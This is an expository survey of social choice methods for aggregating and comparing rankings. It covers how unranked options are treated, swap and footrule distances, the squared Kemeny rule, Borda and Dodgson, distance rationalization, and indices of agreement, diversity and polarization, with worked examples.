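Romano and colleagues set out three ways to treat options that a voter leaves unranked. The first is to assume that the voter did not judge them, and to count a pair only if the voter ranked both options. The second is to assume that the voter considers them equal to each other and worse than all the ranked options, so that every pair counts. The third is to place them below the ranked options without assuming anything about their order among themselves, and to leave out only the pairs in which both options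 are unranked.

If a voter ranks only A and E, in that order, the distance to a group ranking of ABCDE varies a great deal:

| Assumption about B, C and D | Pairs counted | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Not judged | 1 | 0 |
| Worse than A and E, and tied | 10 | 4.5 |
| Worse than A and E, in no known order | 7 | 3 |

Leaving out unjudged options is right when the voter had no chance to assess them or was not allowed to rank them. In the Eurovision Song Contest, jurors cannot rank their own country's song. Romano and colleagues leave that song out of each juror's comparisons, because putting it last would imply the juror thought it was the worst.

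Romano and colleagues' analysis of film ratings shows how much the choice can matter. They used about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users, each of whom had rated only a small share of the films. When they treated unrated films as not judged, *The Godfather* came first, followed by *The Shawshank Redemption* and *Schindler's List*. When they tied unrated films for last place, *American Beauty* came first, and the top ten were the ten films with the most ratings. Only four films were in both top tens. A survey in which 5,000 people each scored 10 of 100 kinds of sushi gave a similar result. When unscored kinds were tied for last, a group ranking limited to five places had the four kinds scored by the most people in the first four places and the other 96 tied for fifth.

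Tying unrated films for last place thus produces a ranking that mostly reflects how many people watched each film. Leaving them out avoids this problem but does not make the ratings a fair sample. People tend to watch films they expect to like, so a film's ratings may come mainly from people inclined to like it. Also, for 18 per cent of the pairs, no user had rated both films, so their order depends entirely on comparisons with other films.

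When a question asks for a fixed number of favourites, it makes sense to assume that the unranked options are worse but in no known order. In a 2001 Eurobarometer survey, 12,765 people chose the three of seven sources that they would trust most to explain a disaster, and ranked them. Someone who chose scientists, doctors and journalists placed them above companies and the government, but did not say that companies and the government were equally trustworthy.

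Either way of putting the unchosen sources last gave the same top three: scientists, environmental associations and doctors. The results differed when Romano and colleagues sorted the sources into three ranked groups, with ties within each group. Treating the unchosen sources as tied put scientists alone at the top, environmental associations and doctors next, and the other four sources at the bottom. Leaving their order open put all three leading sources at the top, then journalists, consumer organizations and the government, with companies alone at the bottom. The artificial ties hid evidence in the respondents' choices that they trusted companies least.

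These two treatments lead to the same group ranking if that ranking must be strict. Treating a pair that a voter leaves unranked as a tie then adds one half to the distance whichever way the group orders the pair, so the total rises by the same amount for every possible group ranking. If the group ranking may contain ties, treating unranked pairs as ties favours tying options that voters rarely rank.

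### Comparing voters who skipped different options

Leaving out pairs that a voter did not rank works when comparing the voter with a complete group ranking, but it causes problems when comparing voters with each other. Someone who ranks only A is at distance 0 from everybody. The triangle inequality also fails, because the rankings AB and BA are 1 apart although each is at distance 0 from the voter who ranks only A.

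Cook and colleagues avoid this by treating "tied" and "not compared" as different answers. A strict preference, a tie and a missing comparison are each half a reversal from one another, and two opposite preferences are a full reversal apart. The resulting distance is a metric and gives the same median ranking as leaving out the missing comparisons, provided that the group ranking orders or ties every pair. A missing comparison is half a reversal from both a strict preference and a tie, so it adds the same amount to the total for every such group ranking.

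Voters who rank more options also make more comparisons, which gives them more influence over the total distance. Yoo and colleagues illustrate this with eleven judges and five options. Ten judges rank only two options each:

| Number of judges | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | AB |
| 2 | BC |
| 3 | CD |
| 2 | DE |
| 1 | BE |

The eleventh judge ranks all five options in the order EDCBA. The ranking ABCDE agrees with all of the first ten judges but reverses all ten of the eleventh judge's pairs, so its total is 10. The rankings ECDAB and CDEAB tie for the smallest total, 7. Both put B below C, although two of the three judges who compared B and C preferred B.

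Yoo and colleagues correct this by dividing each judge's distance by the number of pairs they ranked. The eleventh judge's complete disagreement with ABCDE then counts as 1, as it would for a judge who ranked only two options. The total for ABCDE falls to 1, compared with 5.2 for ECDAB and 3.4 for CDEAB, so ABCDE becomes the group ranking. With the same correction, the correlation between two incomplete rankings can range from −1 to 1. Without it, if two voters rank only A and B out of three options, in opposite orders, the tau-x between their rankings is −1/3.

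Without normalization, people who review more products on a website have more influence on the result, and Yoo and colleagues warn that this could encourage spam. Someone who has rated 200 films has compared 19,900 pairs, about 105 times as many as someone who has rated 20.

But normalization gives a single comparison by a judge who ranked two options ten times the weight of one by a judge who ranked five. This is appropriate if each judge should have an equal vote. If the judges are trying to find a correct ranking and all their comparisons are equally reliable, the unequal weights waste information. Romano and colleagues weight comparisons equally, so judges who rank more pairs have more influence.

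### Placing unranked options

The footrule needs a place number for every option, including the ones that a voter has left out. The averaged convention gives all the unranked options the average of the places left over. The pessimistic convention gives each of them the last place, m. With five options, a voter who ranks ABC puts D and E in place 4.5 under the averaged convention and in place 5 under the pessimistic one. The two committee members' rankings, ABC and AE, then compare as follows:

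| Convention | A | B | C | D | E | Footrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Pessimistic | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

The averaged convention gives each unranked option the average of the remaining places. D's position therefore differs by half a place between the two members' rankings, although neither member ranked it, because the first member left out two options and the second left out three.

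Duchin and Tapp show that this side effect matters if the distance is supposed to reflect small changes to a ballot. They allow a voter to exchange two ranked options, add an option to the end of the list, or remove the last one. Under the pessimistic convention, the footrule between two truncated rankings always equals the length of the shortest route made up of such changes, but it can be smaller under the averaged convention.

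The natural way to change a ballot that ranks only A into one that ranks only B is to add B, swap A and B, and then remove A. With five options, these changes have lengths of 3, 2 and 3 under the pessimistic convention, and their total of 8 equals the direct distance. Under the averaged convention, the total is also 8, but the direct distance is only 5. The route is longer because adding B moves C, D and E down half a place each, and removing A moves them back up. Matching the direct distance would require an extra step straight from one ballot to the other, and Duchin and Tapp find that the number of such steps grows explosively.

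This is a good reason to use the pessimistic convention when studying how ballots change, but it does not show that voters consider all the unranked options as bad as a last choice. The averaged convention is more natural if a voter has unknown preferences among the unranked options, because it gives each one the average of the places it might have taken. It also keeps the total Borda points the same for every ballot. With five options, a voter who ranks only A gives A 4 points under either convention. The others get 1.5 points each under the averaged convention and none under the pessimistic one. The pessimistic convention therefore gives a voter who wants to help A as much as possible a stronger reason to leave every rival off the ballot.

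The averaged convention also works better when ties can occur anywhere, because only it keeps the footrule between one and two times the Kemeny distance. Both conventions preserve these bounds for truncated rankings, and the bounds also hold for strict rankings. In one of Duchin and Tapp's examples, ten options are tied with X in the first group, and B and Y are tied in the second. Exchanging X and Y produces a ranking at Kemeny distance 12 from the original. If each option takes the lowest place in its group, X and Y move two places each, so the footrule is 4. With averaged places, it is 13.

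### Learning what voters meant

Knowing whether a voter considered the unranked options helps most in choosing between these treatments. Viewing records can show which films a user has watched, and a committee can record which applications each member has read. If a member never opened D's application, D should be left out of that member's comparisons. If the member read all five applications and was asked for the best three, the other two applicants should be placed below those three.

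The meaning of an incomplete ranking also depends on whether the ballot had room for a complete one. If a form has only three lines, a ranking of three options doesn't show whether the voter considers the rest tied. Even with a line for every option, a voter who stops early may be indifferent among the rest, unfamiliar with them or tired. Letting voters mark options as "equal" or "no opinion" would separate some of these cases before anyone has to choose a distance.

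After a vote, a follow-up survey could ask some voters to compare options they left unranked. If most say the options are equally good, it is reasonable to treat blanks as ties. If most have a clear preference, the blanks hide an order, and the answers can help to set the penalty p. For example, if these voters agree with another voter's stated order 70 per cent of the time, a p of 0.3 would predict the number of hidden reversals better than 1/2 would, but the distance would no longer satisfy the triangle inequality.

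## Whether the choice of distance changes the group ranking

A group looking for the ranking closest to its members' rankings has to choose how to measure disagreement, for instance by swaps or by places moved. It also has to choose whether to minimize the total of the distances or the total of their squares. Either choice can change the result, as four small groups show:

| Voters' rankings | Total swap distance | Total footrule | Total of squared swap distances | Total squared displacement |
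|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ABC, 2 BCA | ABC | ABC | BAC | BAC |
| 3 ABC, 2 CBA | ABC | ABC | BAC or ACB | ABC |
| 4 ABC, 1 ACB, 1 CAB, 3 CBA | ACB | ABC | ACB | ACB |
| 6 ABC, 3 BAC, 5 BCA, 5 CAB | ABC | BAC | ABC | BAC |

Minimizing the total swap distance is Kemeny's usual method, and minimizing the total squared swap distance is the squared Kemeny rule. Minimizing squared displacement ranks the options by Borda score. In the first group, the ranking depends only on whether the distances are squared, while in the last group it depends only on whether they are measured in swaps or places.

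### Totals, squares and majorities

ABC has the lowest total under both distances in the first two groups because three of the five voters submitted it. If more than half of the voters submit the same ranking, that ranking is the median under any metric. Replacing it with another ranking at distance t adds t to the total for each voter in the majority and, by the triangle inequality, subtracts at most t for each other voter. The majority is larger, so the total rises. If exactly half of the voters submit the same ranking, replacing it cannot lower the total, but another ranking may tie with it.

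Squared distances do not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the argument does not apply to them. In the first group, changing the result from ABC to BAC raises the total squared distance by 1 for each of the three ABC voters but lowers it by 3 for each of the two BCA voters.

Lederer and colleagues accept this majority guarantee for elections but think it rules out Kemeny's usual method for a hotel booking site. A user might ask for a list that gives 60 per cent of the weight to price, 30 per cent to reviews and 10 per cent to location. Kemeny's usual method would sort the list by price alone.

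The squared rule divides the influence in proportion to the weights when there are only two input rankings. Suppose they disagree on d pairs, the first has a share α of the weight, and the result lies between them at distance x from the first. The total of the squares is then

αx² + (1 − α)(d − x)²,

which is smallest when x = (1 − α)d, or at the nearest whole number. Without the squares, the expression is a straight line in x, so its smallest value is at one end, and the ranking with more weight wins outright.

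Lederer and colleagues applied the squared rule to six hotels in New Haven, Connecticut, whose rankings by price and by user score disagreed on ten pairs. With 70 per cent of the weight on price, the combined ranking followed the price order on seven of those pairs and the score order on three. The cheapest hotel, which also had the lowest score, came second with 70 per cent of the weight on price and fifth with 30 per cent.

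The rule also takes an average when there are more than two rankings, provided that they all lie on one shortest route between two opposite rankings. In another of their examples, the route from ABCDE to EDCBA has ten swaps, and the voters are at four points along it:

| Share of voters | Ranking | Swaps from ABCDE |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | ABCDE | 0 |
| 30% | BCADE | 2 |
| 10% | BCDEA | 4 |
| 30% | EDCBA | 10 |

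The median position is 2, so Kemeny's usual method gives BCADE. The average is 4, so the squared rule gives BCDEA. The second ranking is two swaps closer to the voters at the far end, but it puts A last even though 60 per cent of the voters prefer A to D and A to E.

For other groups the guarantee is weaker. Lederer and colleagues prove that an input ranking with a share α of the weight is never further from the result than √((1 − α)/α) times the maximum swap distance, M. Choosing that ranking would give a total of at most (1 − α)M², while a result at distance D from it has a total of at least αD². Because the rule picks the smallest total, αD² can be no more than (1 − α)M². With 80 per cent of the weight, D is at most half the maximum. With 60 per cent, the limit is 82 per cent of the maximum, whereas in a two-ranking group a ranking with that weight would lose only 40 per cent of the disputed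 pairs. A separate bound shows that, when there are many options, the rule never returns the exact reverse of a ranking with more than a quarter of the weight. Kemeny's usual method can return the exact reverse of a ranking with 49 per cent.

Their simulations show a similar contrast. They generated 100 profiles of 40 rankings each by placing options and rankings on a map, with three quarters of the rankings around one point and a quarter around another. Kemeny's usual method gave results inside the larger cluster, and the squared rule's results fell between the two clusters.

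A hotel site could instead average the prices and scores themselves, which contain more information than the two rankings. Lederer and colleagues respond that averaging requires a common scale, that there is no principled way to put prices in the hundreds and scores out of ten on one, and that averages are more sensitive to extreme values.

Borda's method also minimizes a sum of squares, but it is not proportional in this sense. With three voters for ABC and two for CBA, A's average place is 1.8, B's is 2 and C's is 2.2, so the Borda order is ABC, which agrees with the minority on none of the three pairs. The squared Kemeny rule gives a tie between BAC and ACB, each of which agrees with the minority on one pair. Lederer and colleagues prove that among all methods that minimize the sum of one score per voter, only the squared Kemeny rule is proportional for every group with two distinct rankings.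 A committee that wants proportional influence therefore has to square the swap distances rather than the places moved.

### Swaps against places

The nine-voter group in the opening table has no majority cycle. A beats B by 6 to 3 and C by 5 to 4, and C beats B by 5 to 4. The Kemeny ranking, ACB, follows these majorities, with a total distance of 11 against 12 for ABC. Under the footrule, the totals are 18 for ABC and 22 for ACB, so the median ranking is ABC, which puts B above C although five of the nine voters prefer C to B.

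The difference comes from the voters with opposite rankings. A voter for ABC and a voter for CBA together add 3 to the swap total of every group ranking, so such a pair has no effect on the choice. Removing three of these pairs leaves one voter each for ABC, ACB and CAB, and ACB is one swap from each of the other two.

Under the footrule, each of the three opposed pairs adds 4 to a ranking's total distance if the ranking puts B second and 6 if it does not, because both voters in the pair put B second. These pairs give ABC an advantage of 6 over ACB, which is closer to the three remaining voters by only 2. Someone who thinks that opposed voters cancel out will prefer the Kemeny ranking, while someone who takes the agreement of seven of the nine voters on B's place as evidence of where B belongs will prefer the footrule ranking.

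Donald Saari and Vincent Merlin use the nineteen-voter group in *A geometric examination of Kemeny's rule*. In this group, five voters hold each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, which form a balanced cycle. Of the other four voters, one ranks ABC and three rank BAC. The cycle has no effect under the footrule, since ABC, BCA and CAB together add 8 to the total distance of every group ranking. The footrule and Borda's method therefore depend only on the other four voters and give BAC.

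Under the swap distance, each set of three voters in the cycle adds 4 to the totals of ABC, BCA and CAB, but 5 to those of the other three rankings. Five such sets give ABC an advantage of 5 over BAC. The remaining four voters favour BAC by only 2, so the Kemeny ranking is ABC.

Saari and Merlin think this is a serious fault in Kemeny's method. In a balanced cycle, every option is first once, second once and last once, so none has a better claim than the others. The pairwise tally for these voters could also come from people whose own preferences were cyclic. The method therefore gives weight to a pattern that no individual voter holds. A defender can answer that ten of the fifteen voters in the cycle prefer A to B, and that a group choosing only between those two would count all ten.

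Adding a balanced cycle of voters or a pair of voters with opposite rankings does not change the Borda ranking, because each of these groups adds the same number of points to every option. *A Comparison of Some Distance-Based Choice Rules in Ranking Environments* (Nurmi, 2004) considers the three-option case and treats this property as a form of robustness. It is an advantage only if those voters should have no influence on the result.

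Another of Nurmi's examples shows how much the group ranking can differ when distance is measured in swaps rather than places. Five voters submit ABC, three submit BCA and three submit CBA. Six of the eleven put A last, so A is a Condorcet loser, an option that every other option beats one on one. The Kemeny ranking is BCA. The footrule totals are 24 for ABC, 26 for BCA and 26 for CBA, so the footrule puts A first.

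If every voter reverses their ranking, the footrule's median ranking reverses too. A then comes last in the group ranking, although six of the eleven voters put it first. A complete ranking shared by more than half of the voters is the median ranking under every metric, but this guarantee does not extend to a shared first choice.

The footrule can also penalize an option for gaining support. Nurmi gives a group of fifteen:

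| Ranking | Voters before | Voters after |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 3 | 7 |
| ACB | 4 | 0 |
| BCA | 5 | 5 |
| CBA | 3 | 3 |

The only change is that four voters move B up from third to second. The footrule's median ranking changes from BCA to ABC, so B loses first place, while the Kemeny ranking stays BCA. If people expect extra support never to harm an option, this is a strong reason to prefer the swap distance.

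### How far apart the results can be

Nurmi distinguishes between comparing methods by how far apart their results can be and by how often they differ. In the best-known theorem on how far apart results can be, Saari and Merlin prove that Borda's method always ranks the first option in a Kemeny ranking above the last one. Conversely, Kemeny's method always ranks Borda's first option above Borda's last, and there are no other restrictions on how the two rankings can differ.

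With three options, the Kemeny and Borda rankings differ by at most one swap of adjacent options. If the Kemeny ranking is ABC, Borda's method must put A above C, so apart from ties its ranking can only be ABC, ACB or BAC.

The restriction becomes much weaker as options are added. With ten options, the Borda order can reverse the first nine places of the Kemeny ranking and keep the tenth. This satisfies both conditions, but the two rankings disagree on 36 of 45 pairs. Saari and Merlin also prove that no restriction connects Kemeny's method with any method other than Borda's that assigns points to places. For example, ranking options by their number of first places can give the exact reverse of the Kemeny ranking.

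These theorems show only what can happen for some profile, which may be an unusual one. They don't measure how much a group loses by using the other method. The Diaconis–Graham bounds imply that the footrule's median ranking has at most twice the Kemeny ranking's total swap distance. In Nurmi's eleven-voter example, the totals are much closer than that, 15 for ABC and 13 for BCA, even though A moves from first place to last.

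### How often the results differ in Scottish elections

Duchin and Tapp compared the swap distance and the footrule on ballots from 1,070 ward elections in the Scottish council elections of 2007, 2012, 2017 and 2022. The wards had from three to 14 candidates, most often seven. For each ward, they used each distance to look for a centre, which is the cast ballot with the smallest total distance to all the others. They extended the swap distance to handle ties, and for the footrule they put unranked candidates in last place.

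The two centres were the same ballot in about 800 wards, or 74.6 per cent. Duchin and Tapp then looked for the best pair of centres, counting each voter's distance to the nearer one. Both centres in the pair matched in 73.5 per cent of the wards, nearly as often, although this requires two matches instead of one.

The distances also sorted voters into similar blocs, with an average of about 4 per cent of ballots placed differently. Duchin and Tapp also tried a method that represents ballots as points and uses the squared straight-line distances between them. With that method, switching between pairwise comparisons and places changed the bloc of only 2 per cent of ballots. Switching from totals to squares changed the bloc of 7 per cent. Squaring may not be the only reason for the larger figure, because the squared method also allows a centre to be an average that matches no ballot.

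Their detailed example is the Pentland Hills ward of Edinburgh in 2017, where seven candidates stood and 11,315 people voted. With two blocs, every version of the method gave one centre that ranked only the two Conservatives and another that started with the same two Scottish National Party candidates. After those two, some versions added the Green candidate, some the Labour candidate and some both. With three blocs, all the versions gave the same centres.

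The percentages count anything short of an exact match as a mismatch, so they do not distinguish a small difference of this kind from a different first choice. They also compare only ballots that somebody cast, so complete median rankings might agree more or less often. Voters in Pentland Hills ranked 3.2 candidates on average, so there were few lower places where rankings could differ. The choice of distance may matter more for a committee whose members each rank ten applicants.

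The frequency of disagreement also depends on how people form their preferences. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) simulated deliberation, using several distances to model how participants revise their rankings. When participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to create incoherent group preferences, such as majority cycles, rather than eliminate them. For discussion to make the choice of method unimportant, group members must therefore be willing to change their minds.

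### The same distance with a different kind of agreement

Kemeny's usual method finds the smallest number of swaps that would make all the voters submit the same ranking. A method can also use a weaker kind of agreement, such as a shared first choice. Distance rationalization describes a voting method by a type of consensus and a distance to it. The group's result is the one given by the nearest consensus profile.

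Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, in *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules*, review many such descriptions, including these:

| Method | Consensus | How changes count |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | All voters submit the same ranking | Swaps |
| Footrule median | All voters submit the same ranking | Places moved |
| Borda | All voters have the same first choice | Swaps |
| Dodgson | One option is a Condorcet winner | Swaps |
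| Plurality | All voters have the same first choice | Ballots changed |

With m options, a voter who ranks an option in place a gives it m − a points under Borda's method, and moving it to first takes a − 1 adjacent swaps. The swaps and points always add up to m − 1, so the option that takes the fewest swaps across all voters has the most points. Borda's method therefore minimizes the swaps needed to reach a shared first choice, and it also minimizes squared displacement from a shared ranking.

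Dodgson's method chooses the option that needs the fewest swaps to become a Condorcet winner. Plurality chooses the option with the most first places. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) shows that this is the option that can become everyone's first choice by changing the fewest ballots, where any change to a ballot counts as 1.

Plurality, Borda's method and Dodgson's method each give a different winner in the earlier 21-voter election with four options. Eight voters put A first, seven put B first and six put C first. A wins under plurality because making it everyone's first choice would change 13 ballots, compared with 14 for B and 15 for C. B wins under Borda's method. An option that all 21 voters put first would have 63 Borda points, while B has 44 and C has 38, so making B everyone's first choice takes 19 swaps, compared with 25 for C. C wins under Dodgson's method because it is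 already the Condorcet winner and needs no swaps.

Even two methods that both respect Condorcet winners and both count swaps can give opposite results. Nurmi has an example with 29 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 10 | DABC |
| 8 | BCAD |
| 7 | CABD |
| 4 | DCAB |

D loses to each of A, B and C by 15 to 14. If one voter moved D from last to first, which takes three swaps, D would beat all three. A, B and C form a cycle with larger majorities, so C needs four swaps to beat every other option, A five and B seven. Dodgson's method therefore chooses D, while the Kemeny ranking, CABD, puts D last.

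Nurmi also reports general results of this kind. Thomas Ratliff proved that Dodgson's winner can occupy any position in the Kemeny or Borda ranking, and Christian Klamler proved that the Kemeny winner can come last in Dodgson's ranking. The type of consensus can therefore matter as much as the distance, so a group that has agreed to count swaps still has to choose a type of consensus.

Nearly every method can be described by a consensus and a distance, so having such a description is not in itself a point in a method's favour. Elkind and colleagues prove that one exists for any method under which each option could be the sole winner of some profile. They treat every profile with a sole winner as a consensus. They link two profiles if one has a sole winner that is also among the winners of the other, and define distance as the number of links on the shortest route. A profile with several winners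 is then one link from a consensus on each of them, and at least two links from a consensus on any other option. The nearest consensus therefore always gives the method's winners, but only because the method's own results determined the links.

A similar construction works for a type of consensus chosen in advance, as long as the method elects the consensus winner whenever that consensus exists. The same method can also be described in more than one way. *Distance rationalization of social rules* (2016) points out that Copeland's method, which scores options by their pairwise wins and losses, follows from two different types of consensus with the same distance.

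Elkind and colleagues respond by allowing only distances that start from a distance between individual rankings, such as the swap distance or the footrule, and combine the voters' distances with a fixed formula, such as their sum or maximum. All the methods in the table above meet this requirement, but the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, does not meet it for any of the standard types of consensus.

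Simple descriptions can also be wrong, which shows that they have some content. A method of Young's chooses the option that needs the fewest voters removed to become a Condorcet winner. Tommi Meskanen and Nurmi described it as choosing the Condorcet winner of the nearest profile that has one, where distance is the number of ballots changed. *Rationalizations of Condorcet-Consistent Rules via Distances of Hamming Type* (2010) notes that this does not give Young's method. Replacing a ballot can change the margin between two options by two votes, while removing one changes it by only one, so the two counts can favour different options.

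## Comparing groups and measuring agreement within them

Two almost identical groups can have opposite Kemeny rankings. Suppose one group has 51 voters for ABC and 49 for CBA, while another has 49 for ABC and 51 for CBA. Their Kemeny rankings are ABC and CBA, which are three swaps apart, the maximum for three options. But a random voter from the first group and a random voter from the second are 1.5006 swaps apart on average, barely more than the average of 1.4994 for two voters drawn independently from the same group.

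A reversal like this can easily happen by chance. If both groups were random samples of 100 from a population split evenly between ABC and CBA, their group rankings would be exact opposites about 42 per cent of the time.

A distance of zero can be just as misleading, because a unanimous group and a narrowly divided one can have the same group ranking.

### The average distance between voters

A simple measure of agreement within a group is the mean swap distance between two of its members. The pairwise tally is enough to calculate it. If n_xy voters prefer X to Y and n_yx prefer Y to X, then n_xy × n_yx pairs of voters disagree about those two options. Adding these products over all pairs of options and dividing by the number of pairs of voters gives

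mean distance = Σ n_xy n_yx / (n(n−1)/2).

With three voters for ABC and two for BCA, the products are 3 × 2 for A and B, 3 × 2 for A and C, and 5 × 0 for B and C. They add up to 12, and five voters form ten pairs, so the mean distance is 1.2.

A similar calculation compares two groups. Suppose a share p of one group and a share q of the other prefer X to Y. A random voter from each group will disagree about X and Y with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two independent draws from the same group disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) in the first group and 2q(1 − q) in the second. Subtracting the average of these two probabilities from the first one leaves (p − q)², so over all pairs of options the mean distance between the groups exceeds the average distance within them by

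Σ (p − q)².

In the opening example, p and q differ by 0.02 on each of the three pairs, so the excess is 3 × 0.0004 = 0.0012. Other pairs of groups give very different results:

| First group | Second group | Distance between group rankings | Mean distance between groups | Average distance within groups | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 ABC, 49 CBA | 49 ABC, 51 CBA | 3 | 1.5006 | 1.4994 | 0.0012 |
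| 51 ABC, 49 CBA | 100 ABC | 0 | 1.47 | 0.7497 | 0.7203 |
| 100 ABC | 100 CBA | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The groups in the second row differ 600 times as much as those in the first by this measure, although their group rankings are the same. Feigin and Alvo also compare the diversity between groups with the average diversity within them. Their approach works with the footrule and Spearman's rho as well as Kendall's tau.

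Independent draws can pick the same voter twice. If the groups are samples from larger populations, it is better to average over pairs of different voters. In the opening example, this gives an average distance of 1.515 within each group. The average distance between the groups is smaller, at 1.5006, so the samples provide no evidence that the populations differ.

Anyone who reports a distance between two group rankings should also report each group's size, the mean distance between rankings within it, and its margin on each pair of options. The margins show whether a few voters could have reversed the result, and the mean distances show whether the groups differ much compared with the differences within them. Publishing each group's pairwise tallies would let readers calculate all three, and ten options produce only 45 pairs.

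### Kendall's W and measures of consensus

Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, measures agreement by places instead of pairs. It starts from the sum of the places that the voters give each option, which also determines the Borda order. If Q is the sum of the squared differences between these sums and their mean, then

W = 12Q/(n²(m³ − m)).

W is 1 when all voters submit the same ranking and 0 when all options have the same rank sum. For the five voters, the rank sums are 9, 8 and 13, so Q is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 and W is 0.28. The mean Spearman's rho across pairs of voters is (nW − 1)/(n − 1), or 0.1 here. This is weak evidence of agreement, because five people ranking three options at random would produce a W of at least 0.28 about 37 per cent of the time.

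A group split evenly between ABC and CBA has a W of zero, but 100 people ranking at random would be very unlikely to split this way. A W near zero therefore doesn't show that the answers are essentially random, although people sometimes read it that way.

In *The Measurement of Consensus*, Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz (2008) set out four conditions for a measure of agreement within a group. It should treat voters alike and options alike. When a voter swaps two neighbouring options, the effect on the measure should not depend on how anyone ranks other pairs. The swap should increase consensus if it brings the voter into line with a majority of the other voters, and leave it unchanged if the others are evenly divided.

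They prove that every measure meeting these conditions gives each pair of options a value that increases with the size of its margin, then adds up the values. If one group's margins, sorted by size, are never smaller than the corresponding margins of another group and are sometimes larger, the first group has more consensus under every such measure.

In other cases, the result depends on the values. One measure averages the margins, while the mean distance between voters depends on the squared margins, because n_xy × n_yx = (n² − margin²)/4. The margins are 1, 1 and 5 for the five voters above, and 3, 3 and 1 for a group with three voters for ABC, one for ACB and one for CBA. Both groups have the same average margin, but the mean distance is 1.2 in the first and 1.4 in the second, because squaring gives more weight to the first group's unanimous preference for B over C. Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz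 include both approaches in a family of measures with one adjustable parameter, which determines whether a voter's change of mind matters more on a divisive pair or on a nearly settled one.

### Split groups and varied groups

Suppose three of six voters submit the ranking ABC and the other three submit CBA. In another group of six, each voter submits a different ranking of the same three options. Both groups divide three to three on every pair of options, so any measure that uses only the pairwise tally gives them the same value.

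In *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (2023), Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues note that earlier authors used essentially the same index to measure diversity in one case and polarization in another. The index is 1 minus the average margin, with margins expressed as a share of the group. Faliszewski and colleagues argue that it measures only disagreement, which can come from two opposing camps or from a wide range of opinions.

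Hashemi and Endriss had already distinguished three meanings of diversity: the number of different rankings in the group, the total distance between its members, and their distance from a compromise ranking. Counting different rankings does separate the two groups of six, but it treats two rankings that differ by one swap the same as two that are complete opposites.

Faliszewski and colleagues instead ask how much closer the voters would be to a central ranking if the group could have several. Let κ₁ be the total distance to the best single ranking, and κ₂ the total when there are two central rankings and each voter counts only the distance to the nearer one. In both groups of six, κ₁ is 9. With two central rankings, the total falls to 0 for the split group but only to 4 for the varied one. The polarization index is

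P = 2(κ₁ − κ₂)/(n × m(m−1)/2).

Their diversity index continues with three, four and more central rankings. It adds κ₁, κ₂/2, κ₃/3 and so on, and divides the sum by n × m(m−1)/2. With their agreement index, which is the average margin as a share of the group, this gives:

| Group | Agreement | Diversity | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ABC | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 ABC, 3 CBA | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| One voter for each of the six rankings | 0 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
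| 3 ABC, 2 BCA | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The last two rows show that the polarization index can be misleading for short lists. The group with one voter for each ranking has a slightly higher index than the five voters, who form two blocs. With only three options, every ranking is within one swap of either ABC or CBA, so a second central ranking brings voters closer to a center even when there are no blocs. For a group that contains every ranking equally often, Faliszewski and colleagues report a polarization of 0.232 with eight options, 0.13 with 20 and 0.024 with 500. Comparing the polarization of two groups is therefore safest when they rank the same number of options.

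They tested the indices on 292 profiles, each with eight options and 96 voters, mostly generated by random models. The agreement index was higher for profiles closer to unanimity, the polarization index for those closer to an even split, and the diversity index for those closer to full variety. Each index's correlation with the corresponding distance was below −0.9. They acknowledge that the diversity index needs a better scale, because its value for a fully varied group grows with the number of options.

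Duchin and Tapp describe polarization as the separation between blocs relative to the spread within them, which requires deciding how many blocs there are. To do this, they use a silhouette score, which compares each ballot's average distance to its own bloc with its average distance to the nearest other bloc. But in simulated elections with nine options and three built-in blocs, two and three blocs looked equally suitable by this score when the ballots were widely scattered.

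*Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026) adapts these ideas to ballots on which voters approve or reject each option. A central ballot is easy to find by following the majority on each option separately. But the paper's index of agreement with that ballot was zero for most of the real elections in one large collection, so it could not distinguish those elections.

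### Comparing whole profiles

Another way to compare two groups of equal size is to pair each voter in one with a voter in the other so that the total distance between paired rankings is as small as possible. In the opening example, 98 of the 100 pairs can match exactly, and the rankings in each of the other two pairs are three swaps apart. The total distance is 6 out of a possible 300, or 0.06 per pair.

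Matching can also detect differences that the pairwise tally misses. For the split and varied groups of six, the excess of between-group over within-group distance is zero, but the best matching has a total distance of 4 swaps, or two thirds of a swap per voter. However, matching requires everyone's full ranking.

Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues (2019), in *How Similar Are Two Elections?*, also allow the options to be renamed, so that they can compare elections with different candidates. The two groups in the opening example are then at distance zero, because swapping the names A and C turns one into the other. A group that unanimously submits ABC is also at distance zero from one that unanimously submits CBA. This distance can help researchers choose varied test cases for voting methods or check whether a random model produces realistic elections, but it cannot show whether two groups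 want the same things.

Comparing profiles with different numbers of options is harder. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) listed this and incomplete ballots among the most pressing problems for future research. In *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes*, Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026) prove that no extension of the 2019 swap distance can meet three modest requirements: whatever the profiles' sizes, the distance should be zero between two unanimous profiles, between two evenly split profiles, and between two profiles in which every ranking is equally common.

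Profiles with three and four options show why. On a scale where the largest possible distance is 1, an evenly split profile and a fully varied one are 4/9 apart with three options and 11/18 apart with four. If changing the number of options made no difference to either kind of profile, the triangle inequality would make these two distances equal.

Their alternative reduces each profile to three numbers, for diversity, agreement and polarization, and takes the straight-line distance between them. It meets the first two requirements exactly and comes closer to meeting the third as the number of options grows. It also works well with truncated ballots. When voters ranked at least half of the options, truncation moved most test profiles by less than 5 per cent of the largest distance in the data, but it moved evenly split profiles by up to 30 per cent.

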